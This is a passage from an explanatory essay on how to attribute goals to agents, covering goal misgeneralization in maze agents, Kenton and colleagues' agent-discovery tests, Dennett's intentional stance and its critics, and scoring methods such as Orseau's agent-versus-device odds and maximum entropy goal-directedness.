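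This is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences, even though their training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. Those preferences also depended on earlier training, since agents still favored features of the first object after training on the second. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could produce very different preferences. Agents now rewarded for the same thing may therefore have different preferences if their earlier rewards differed.

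Shape usually mattered more than color in Brown and Young's mazes, whereas Langosco's agents had chosen the yellow gem over the red line. We can't predict which of two goals an agent will learn just from knowing that both fit the training equally well, and the answer from one set of mazes may not apply to another.

### Changing what actions do

Another kind of test changes the effects of an agent's actions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

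In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips and ends up in the opposite square from the one it chose. We can work out the best choice under different conditions:

| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
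|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese switches to the left in the second and third rows, provided it knows about the change, perhaps from repeated trials. A mouse with a habit of going right goes right in all three.

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so we still need to find out which it cares about for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues test this by making the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it goes. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. We could separate (a) from (c) in the same way, by giving the corridor agent coins at random and swapping the effects of its left and right moves. An agent that wants to be in cell 6 still has a reason to learn the new controls, but one that wants coins doesn't.

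This test also gives the right answer about the woman, who would press a button she knew created paintings but not one she knew destroyed them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a set of experiments like these correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. The proof assumes that the experimenter can alter how each variable depends on the others. It also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which excludes (e).

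A thermostat fails the test because it wouldn't change its behavior if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a network as an agent, but generally not the trained network once training has stopped.

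This is consistent with the CoinRun results because the two tests apply to different systems. The training process would have produced a different policy if the coin had been elsewhere, so it is reasonable to say the process was optimizing for the coin. The policy it produced, however, heads right. Before asking what "the agent" is optimizing, we have to decide whether we mean the training process or the policy.

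### When a test misleads

An experiment can tell apart only the goals that its designers thought to test. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who reaches for one toy over another, say a bear over a ball, may be avoiding the ball instead of approaching the bear. Earlier researchers studying infants had focused on approach and usually assumed that infants would see the reach that way. Switching the toys' positions doesn't distinguish the two goals, because someone avoiding the ball will still reach for the bear in its new place. Replacing the ball with an unfamiliar toy would help, because only someone who wants the bear would still have a reason to prefer it.

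The corridor has the same problem. After all three tests, we might conclude that an agent pursues the coin, when it actually pursues shiny things and the coin was the only shiny thing we gave it. We could add a shiny button to the corridor, but only if we had already thought of that possibility.

A new situation may also exceed the agent's abilities. If an agent walks past the coin in cell 3, it may not want the coin, or it may not recognize a coin that isn't next to a wall. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned to cross a grid with the target always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. Its policy was a readable decision tree, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned to look for the target. When the experimenters moved the target or the lava, the agent got stuck. Its skills didn't carry over, but getting stuck isn't evidence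 that it wanted to be somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices from Orseau and colleagues to separate these two kinds of failure. In a small grid, they compared a policy that reliably went to the target's old location with one that had memorized a route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the first policy was pursuing a goal, but only about 7% for the second. The method works well when every possible goal is a square on a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

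An agent may also need to learn about a change before it can respond to it. If we swap the corridor agent's controls and it keeps pressing the same button, it may have a fixed habit, or it may not know that the buttons have changed. Letting it practice would settle this, but practice with rewards is also training, and the CoinRun experiments show that even a small share of unusual levels can change which goal an agent learns.

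Langosco and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by never training the agents on the test levels. With software, experimenters can also test a copy and leave the original unchanged, which isn't possible with infants. But if the copy has to be retrained before it can respond to the change, we may learn only what the retrained copy is optimizing.

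## The intentional stance and its critics

Experiments need candidate goals to test, and one way to come up with them is to ask what the system ought to want.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains this approach with the example of a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player would work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but far too slow. From the design stance, the player would trace the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would ask which move is best for a machine that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict by reading the program, so asking for the best move was the only practical method.

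Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to take the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as rational, attributes to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. By default, the observer assumes that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. For people, the default desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Attributing a more unusual belief or desire requires an explanation, such as a trusted friend having passed on a false rumor.

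Applying the procedure to the corridor requires facts that the four moves don't provide. If the agent is a robot that pays for its electricity with coins and can see the whole corridor, it ought to want the coin, which is description (a). If the agent making those same moves is an animal that needs warmth, and the corridor gets warmer toward the right, it ought to want to be as far right as possible, which is (b).

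Beliefs and desires also depend on each other in Dennett's account, as they did in Hausman's. Dennett accepts this circularity and says that only three things anchor it: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that natural selection designed it well. When a prediction fails, people usually first revise the beliefs they attributed to the creature (it hadn't seen the coin), then the importance of its goals, and question its rationality last. An observer could protect any attribution this way, but the excuses eventually become absurd, as in Dennett's example of someone who supposedly didn't think a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

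An attribution must also add predictive power. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that behaves as if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. These attributions add no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and Dennett chose its beliefs and desires to match. McGregor and colleagues prove that in their formal version of the stance, every system can be interpreted this way, though the interpretation may be trivial. A goal such as "do exactly this" fails Dennett's test because nobody can write it down until the run is over.

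The intentional stance could make goals seem to depend on the observer's limitations. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth could predict a stockbroker's phone call without attributing beliefs and desires to the broker. Dennett replies that they would still miss that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market would have responded the same way. In his view, observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

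### Real patterns and their rivals

Critics have doubted that this is enough to make beliefs and desires real. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of a consensus that beliefs and desires do not, strictly speaking, exist, although talking about them is practically indispensable. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain in what sense they do exist.

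Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew every row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, and changed some of the dots at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if no one ever finds that description.

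With the most efficient code, the list of exceptions would have roughly these lengths:

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

The rule itself takes a few dozen more bits. The bars are therefore real at every noise level except 50%, where the message saves no bits even though the same program drew the frame.

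Now suppose Jones bets on each new dot using the bars alone, and expects to lose a third of the time. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones calls noise and loses only 5% of the time, but has to calculate much more. Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones can answer that it makes money and that its simplicity leaves time for more bets. Both patterns are real by Dennett's definition, and which one to use depends on how much money errors lose and how much time calculation takes.

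In a harder case, two competing descriptions are equally accurate. Jones and Brown each attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They usually make the same predictions. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, with no pattern that either could use to improve. One day Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner.

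The same could happen in the corridor. Suppose someone keeps moving the coin and an observer records 100 moves. "Wants the coin" and "wants to be as far right as possible" make the same prediction for 80 of the moves, and 75 of those predictions are correct. They disagree on the other 20, where each is correct ten times, with no discernible pattern. Each description correctly predicts 85 of the 100 moves, and more data of the same kind wouldn't favor either one.

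An observer who knows both descriptions can do better, though, by betting confidently when they agree and at even odds when they don't. This lowers the total surprise over the 100 moves from about 61 bits to about 47, which suggests a third candidate, an agent that wants both to get the coin and to be on the right. A tie between two attributions is a reason to look for another before concluding that nothing could separate them.

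Fodor would look for the answer in the brain. In his view, beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures with the same pattern, and the noise is added afterward, as it was in the frames. Dennett wrote a second program to show that a pattern need not arise this way. It scattered dots most thickly around five centers, with no edges between black and white. It then repeatedly placed a tiny window at random on the frame and made the dots inside match the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step of the program specified where their edges should be. Similarly, a person's behavior might fit clear-cut desires that don't correspond one by one to anything in the brain.

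*Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (Engel, 1995) objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for the use he makes of it, and that he avoids discussing exactly how beliefs and desires relate to the physical level. The first objection is fair if we want to know which goal a system has, because on his account every description that saves a few bits counts as real.

### Whether a further fact breaks the tie

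Dennett answers the tie over Ella by saying that there may be no further fact about what she really believes and wants. The idea comes from W. V. Quine, who argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation is indeterminate. Suppose the speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. One translator writes "rabbit" and another writes "undetached rabbit parts". Quine argued that if the translators also translate words such as "same" and "one" differently, both translations can fit everything the speakers would ever say, and no fact makes one correct and the other wrong.

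In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) argues that evidence from inside a speaker's head need not reveal what the speaker meant. He recalls umpiring a baseball game and shouting "safe" while signaling "out" with his thumb. When the players asked which he had meant, he didn't know. He decided to go by his voice, because he was better at speaking than at hand signals, but anyone else could have reached the same verdict. If a brain scan had found an inner sentence, someone would still have had to interpret it, and the scan might have found one sentence for each call. Dennett accepts that inner evidence would often help, for example by revealing that a puzzling note was in French.

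Donald Davidson agreed with Quine about indeterminacy but thought it harmless. He suggested that two interpretations of a person are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers to the same temperature. Potential shaping fits this comparison, at least for a perfectly rational agent, because the same behavior is always optimal under the original and shaped rewards. But Dennett points out that Jones and Brown make different bets about Ella, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change a prediction about whether the pond will freeze.

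Jonathan Bennett argued in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's real concerns. That seems right, because the tie over Ella requires only two good, noisy descriptions of one person, not a general theory of translation.

Dennett has been less clear about how common such ties are. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, points out that he wrote in one article that there may be no deeper facts, and in a footnote to the same sentence that there are none. In *True Believers*, he had called radically different but equally good interpretations practically negligible for human beings. A simple thermostat's states could be about the temperature of a room or, with different attachments, about the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Each extra sense or ability makes the device harder to fit into a different setting. Dennett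 borrows the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison to a coded message, which is less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer it is.

However, the comparison covers only unrelated solutions. Description (e), in which the agent wants to avoid the coin but always picks the worst move, is (a) with two signs reversed, so observing more behavior doesn't make it less accurate.

### Charity

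An interpreter can exclude (e) only by assuming that the agent is doing reasonably well by its own standards. Davidson made a version of this assumption, the principle of charity, central to interpretation. He held that an interpreter must find a speaker's beliefs mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise the interpreter would have no reason to think the speaker had beliefs.

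David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) proposes several principles for working out what a person believes, wants and means. Lewis imagined trying to do this for a man called Karl, given every physical fact about him. Under one principle, rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under Lewis's version of charity, they should also be the ones that someone with Karl's history ought to have. If Karl has had misleading evidence, the charitable interpretation attributes a false belief to him.

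Charity helps us interpret the woman who destroys paintings by pressing a button. Given her history, she ought to believe that the button creates paintings, so pressing it makes sense if she loves them. Rationalization alone would also allow her to know the truth and hate paintings. In the corridor, rationalization rules out (e), but we need to know something about the agent's history before we can use charity to decide whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end.

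Lewis later added, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), that interpreters should prefer natural contents to gerrymandered ones. "Wants the coin" would then be better than "wants the coin until Tuesday and an empty cell afterward", even if both fit every move so far. He also disagreed with Dennett about ties. He believed, without offering a proof, that if two interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly but differed about someone's beliefs and desires, we hadn't yet found all the constraints. All these principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

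### A coin machine in Panama

Charity helps little with a system too simple to have evidence or needs. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts its detector into a state called Q, and so do some worthless metal slugs. Someone then moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboa has different markings from a US quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so the machine works without adjustment.

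At least three descriptions of the detector's job fit everything it does:

| Job | US quarter triggers Q | Quarter-balboa triggers Q | Slug triggers Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect US quarters | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Detect quarter-balboas | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Detect anything that triggers Q | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Testing more coins can't distinguish between these descriptions, because they predict the same behavior and differ only about which results are mistakes. The last job is a trivial goal because the machine can't fail at it, whatever anyone puts in the slot.

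Dennett answers that the intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine determine what its job is. In Panama it detects quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The inventor has no special authority. In his 1990 article, Dennett mentions an old mainframe computer that now makes a good anchor for a boat mooring, whatever its builders intended. On his view, there need not be an answer to whether the detector's job changed when the machine left the United States or when a Panamanian first bought a drink from it.

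This is easy to accept about a drink machine, because people gave it its purpose. Dennett makes the more surprising claim that the same rules of interpretation apply to people and other animals, with natural selection in place of the designers.

### What the frog is after

A frog snaps at passing flies and lead pellets, but ignores a dead fly lying still beside it. It could be trying to catch flies, food, or small dark moving things. Catching a pellet is a mistake if the goal is flies or food, but a success if the goal is small dark moving things.

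Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander both hold that the frog's evolutionary history determines its goal, because a trait is for whatever effect led natural selection to preserve it. A toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the idea. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would also get through. Similarly, frogs that caught flies had more offspring because flies are nourishing, and an equally nourishing beetle would have done just as well, which counts against flies as the goal.

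Millikan and Neander disagree about the other two candidates, because each played a part at a different point in the same chain of causes:

small dark moving thing → signal in the frog's brain → snap → food → more offspring

Millikan argues that the target had to be food for the snap to do the frog any good, so the signal means roughly "food here" and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Neander argues that natural selection designed the frog's visual system to respond to something small, dark and moving, so a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly and been unlucky. On her account, the frog misperceives when its visual system malfunctions, for instance if nerve damage makes it snap at something large. She argues that this fits how neuroscientists explain amphibian vision.

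The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look when used to attribute goals. The frog's signal can mean "small, dark and moving" while the snap it causes is for getting food. If we attribute goals by selection history, food is the better description of the frog's goal.

Dennett agrees that natural selection designed the frog, but says no one can tell what it selected for without interpretation. When biologists ask why a bird lays four eggs, they assume that there is a good reason and look for the disadvantages of laying three or five. They are applying the intentional stance to natural selection. Dennett concludes that if two accounts of a trait's function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right.

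Millikan argues that uncertain evidence about the past doesn't make the past itself uncertain, since the frog's ancestors had a particular history whether or not any trace of it remains. She accepts that what selection favored is sometimes vague, but thinks doubt about whether the frog is after food or small dark things doesn't spread to its other goals. In Quine's example, by contrast, changing the translation of one word requires changing the translations of many others.

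Millikan's argument is stronger when two properties played different causal roles, as size and color did in the sieve, and Dennett's is stronger when the past never distinguished the candidates. He imagines a people with a word for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. If they encounter acetylene and use the same word, nothing in their history seems to determine whether they are making a mistake.

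Millikan also uses history to explain why the intentional stance works. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You have reason to expect the hidden part to resemble the rest of Stockholm only if you suppose the marks came from a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are a reason to expect more only if something designed the system to act sensibly. Dennett makes a similar point in *True Believers*, where he says the stance works on people partly because evolution designed them to be rational.

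But a system's selected function can be a poor guide to what it will do. A selection rule like Millikan's suggests that the CoinRun agents' goal was to reach the coin, since training rewarded that, but in the tests they generally ran past it. The rule classifies this as a failure to do what training selected them for, which may be what a designer wants to know, but it doesn't predict what the agents will do next.

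A rule based on history also gives a strange answer about systems that have no history. In a thought experiment of Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect physical copy of a person, who walks home and behaves as the original would have. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan's and Neander's theories among the targets of this example, because on such theories Swampman's states have no content, so he would not want dinner even when he asked for it. Dennett does not think the case is worth worrying about. In a 1994 passage that Millikan quotes, he imagines asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron without having a magnet's internal alignment. He says they would have much more important things to worry about, since their whole picture of magnetism depends on such objects not existing.

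### The right behavior from the wrong process

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed a sensible next reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour with a judge. Its answers are as good as a person's, but Block argues that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

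The same objection applies to goals. If the coin can be in any of the seven cells, a corridor agent that looks up its moves in a 49-entry table can behave exactly like one that locates the coin and compares its options. An observer could know the entire policy for that corridor and still not know whether the agent pursues a goal.

Dennett's view seems to commit him to counting Block's machine as a believer. He writes that all there is to being a true believer is being a system whose behavior the intentional strategy reliably predicts, and Millikan reads him as allowing that such a system might have a huge look-up chart inside. He replies that, in practice, we can infer a lot about how a system works inside from rich enough behavior. If a judge talking to Block's machine chose between only a thousand remarks at each turn, the machine's look-up table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries to cover twenty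 turns, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A human brain copes with far more variety than this, so it must generate its responses from some compact set of principles. Anything else that keeps up a person's range of behavior probably does the same.

This is a good reason not to expect to encounter Block's machine, but it is a weaker defense of the definition, because Block needs only the possibility of such a machine to show that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. The defense also doesn't work for small systems, since a table of 49 moves fits easily on a cheap chip. An observer would have to change the corridor in a way the table doesn't cover, or inspect the agent's internals, to find out whether the corridor agent uses one.

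Even a rule that considers a system's internal states may not exclude Block's lookup table. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, count a system as an agent, under a given interpretation, only if its internal states change as the attributed beliefs should and its actions are optimal given those beliefs. But the current position in Block's table records the whole conversation so far. An observer can pair each position with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce after that conversation, so if the stored replies are optimal for some goal, the table counts as an agent. To exclude it, the rule would need a further condition, such as a limit on the number of internal states.

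## Scoring goals by how well they predict behavior

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system's behavior is optimal under some combination of goal and beliefs. In their framework, an observer attributes to the system an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and an event called success, which represents its goal. The system is perfectly rational if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

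Even an agent that flips a coin for each move is optimal if it believes its moves don't affect its chance of success. McGregor and colleagues also prove that for every deterministic policy, there is some combination of goal and beliefs that makes it the only optimal policy.

Suppose the corridor agent that always goes right believes that each move to the right has a 50% chance of bringing success, but that a single move to the left would end its chances forever. It never finds out whether it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to continue. If it keeps going right, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it first goes left on its fourth move, it gets only three chances, so its probability of success is 7/8. If it goes left on its first move, the probability is zero. "Always right" is therefore the only optimal policy. The same construction works for any other policy without randomness,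 if we replace "right" with whatever that policy does in each situation.

A policy that involves chance can't usually be the only optimal one. If flipping a coin to choose between two moves is optimal, then always taking either move is optimal too. The exception is an agent with limited abilities, such as a driver who must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always exiting and never exiting both fail, but exiting with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. No other policy available to a driver without memory does as well.

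The beliefs that fit an agent's behavior can also be misleading. Suppose an agent's first move has a 90% chance of succeeding. Success takes it to room X, and failure takes it to room Y, which looks the same. Pressing A in X would bring a second success, and pressing B in Y would bring a first. Since the agent needs to succeed only once, it should always press B. Someone who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it expected to be in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X.

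Observers can infer more from an agent's behavior if they already know its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that respond well when someone changes parts of their environment. If an agent responds optimally to every such change, then in almost all cases its responses determine exactly how the variables that affect its utility depend on each other. McGregor and colleagues consider an observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs. They acknowledge that their framework cannot rank the attributions it permits, so choosing among them requires some score.

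### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues score explanations by the probability they assign to the observed behavior. In the corridor, four moves to the right favored agents over devices by 3.4 to 1. They tested this method on a simulated system that moved around a walled grid with four colored balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, which gave 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible deterministic devices. Both agents and devices could make mistakes.

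The probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report give these odds:

| What the system did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
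| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent, if goals can change | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Most of these match what people would say, including the fourth, where the system took a very indirect route but still seemed to be going somewhere. But the fifth depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. If agents can't change their goals, the same path favors a device by about a trillion to 1.

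The last row also shows that the method is limited to finding the better of two explanations, even if both are bad. A hypothesis that all four moves were equally likely at every step would have given the random path about 20 times the probability that the devices did.

The thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at the set temperature". The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo reacts to the board without searching ahead, so it is a device in one sense. But describing it as a device requires a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

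A fair comparison is harder when any goal or device is allowed. If we weight descriptions by the length of the shortest program, a device can be described as "the program that plans for this goal", which is longer than the goal by only the length of a planning program. This limits how far any amount of behavior can favor agents. McGregor's construction gives a similar limit in the other direction, because the goal "do what this device does" is only slightly longer than the device.

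Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices that take a long time to compute. But their method doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalizing the length of a goal twice as heavily. This might give sensible results, but we can't infer from the behavior that double is the right penalty.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the technical companion to their first paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that behavior can distinguish agents from other systems in the way Orseau and colleagues assume. Their doubt is justified if every goal is allowed. It doesn't undermine the balloon results, because an observer with a good reason to consider only four goals can still learn which predicts best.

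### How much a goal improves a prediction

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on maximum-entropy methods from inverse reinforcement learning, but an observer can use it to score any proposed objective without assuming that the system is good at achieving it.

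The observer first chooses which of the system's outputs count as decisions, and a utility function to test. Some policies earn a high average utility and others a low one. For each average that is possible, the observer finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This gives a set of model agents that all have the same goal but differ in how well they pursue it. The observer then picks the model that best predicts the real system, and compares it with random guessing:

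MEG = highest average, over the models, of the sum of [log(model's probability of each decision) − log(1/number of options)]

The average is over what the system really does, and the logarithms are natural ones.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with that average also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, on either side. It is a Boltzmann-rational policy with β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is

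0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

For random guessing, the figure is log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. Other mice compare as follows:

| Mouse | Score for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes toward it half the time | 0 |
| Always goes right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Goes toward it 20% of the time | 0.19 |
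| Never goes toward it | 0.69 |

MEG fits β separately for each utility function so that the score doesn't depend on the utility's scale. If β were always 1, a mouse that always got the cheese would seem more goal-directed when we scored the outcomes as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1. When β is fitted, doubling the utility halves the best β, so the score stays the same.

When a system makes many decisions in a row, an algorithm can find the best β by repeating three steps:

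1. Work backward from the last decision to find the value of each action. This is its immediate reward plus a "soft maximum" of the values available afterwards, (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value), which takes every option into account, not just the best.
2. Build the model policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value).
3. Compare average utilities. If the real system earns more than the model, raise β. If it earns less, lower β.

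The prediction's accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so these steps lead to the best β. For a perfectly optimal system, β keeps growing, but the score approaches a finite limit.

If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm can adjust it as well. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to assign a utility to each state and adjusted the network's weights along with β. This search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the score.

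In the corridor, let the utility be 1 for finishing in cell 6 after four moves and 0 otherwise. The agent that goes right four times scores 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.77 nats, or 4 bits, the same as its optimization power. It also scores 4 bits for finishing at the coin, for finishing as far right as possible and for avoiding the coin. When several goals predict the same behavior perfectly, MEG gives them all the same score.

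### Broad goals and narrow ones

MacDermott and colleagues tried their algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows the agent one square closer to the cliff. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy each time:

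| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The score for the true reward falls by about half, although it rises slightly at the end, while the score in the last column stays high. Even with four squares to choose from, the optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward, under which a model agent would also go to the others.

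In the first row, the network scores lower than the true reward. This is probably due to the limits of the search, since the network should be able to represent a reward that depends only on the agent's square.

The same thing happens in the corridor. Suppose an agent wants to finish in cell 4 or beyond. Five of the 16 possible sequences of four moves achieve this, and only one of them ends in cell 6. The scores depend on how the agent chooses among the five:

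| Behavior | Score for finishing in cell 4 or beyond | Score for finishing in cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 1.7 bits | 4 bits |
| Picks one of the five sequences at random | 1.7 bits | 0.15 bits |

Both agents achieve the broad goal every time. An observer who chose the goal with the highest score would be right about the second agent but wrong about the first, which may have gone right four times because it had no reason to switch. MEG's model agents use all equally good options equally often, but many real systems don't. For example, a person who would be happy with any café on the street may still go to the nearest one every morning.

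A prior that favored broad goals could correct for this, but MEG scores a goal only by how well it predicts behavior. Orseau and colleagues also consider how plausible the goal was beforehand. An experiment would be more informative than either method. If we turned the nearest goal squares into cliff, an agent that wanted to reach any of the four would go to one of the remaining squares.

Another CliffWorld experiment tested policies that mixed the best moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008. But with 10% random moves, the network found a utility function that scored 26.1, more than ten times the true reward's score. This is probably because the model agents make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward, while these policies were just as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else.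 If so, an observer who picked the goal that best predicted behavior would again have chosen the wrong one, this time because the assumed planner was wrong.

### What the score depends on

The score depends on which variables the utility function can use. If it can use the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about other variables, such as the agent's position. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model for goals about its own text. But leaving out too many variables can hide a goal. If the coin's position isn't included, an agent that follows the coin may seem to have no goal.

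The highest possible score also grows with the number of decisions and the number of options for each. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 because it makes one choice between two options, and the corridor agent scores four times as much because it makes four such choices. The score measures how much evidence there is, and a longer task provides more, so the agent's higher score doesn't mean it is four times as goal-directed.

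The score also cannot identify a system's ultimate goal. Suppose an agent collects coins to pay for electricity, and its moves affect its electricity supply only through the coins. MacDermott and colleagues prove that some utility function over coins will then score at least as high as any utility function over electricity. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting for its distant effects, but could mistake collecting coins for the agent's ultimate goal.

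Giving negative scores to policies that do worse than random would distinguish the mouse that usually avoids the cheese from the one that usually approaches it. But it wouldn't rule out description (e), in which the agent always picks the worst move for its goal. The same four moves would score 4 bits for getting the coin and −4 for avoiding it, and we would need one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions to conclude that the positive score identifies the goal.

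The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. The mouse that always goes right scores 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the cheese is always on the right, it scores 0.69, like the agents that learned to run right in CoinRun. Even a tiny difference between policies can change the score a lot if it changes which situations arise. Suppose a second corridor agent goes right in every cell except cell 2, where it goes left. Its policy differs from the first agent's in only one of seven entries, but it moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2, so its score for finishing in cell 6 is only 0.09 bits.

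MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under deliberate changes to its environment might separate true goals from ones that predict well only in familiar situations. This would combine their measure with the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues propose. It would also require more access than the basic measure, which already requires more than recorded behavior because the observer needs to know what other policies would have achieved.

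### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are variations on a maze with no cheese, where every policy is optimal. In one, a mouse seems to be collecting black holes, because whichever way it moves, it ends up in one. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model, since its moves lead to different states with the same utility.

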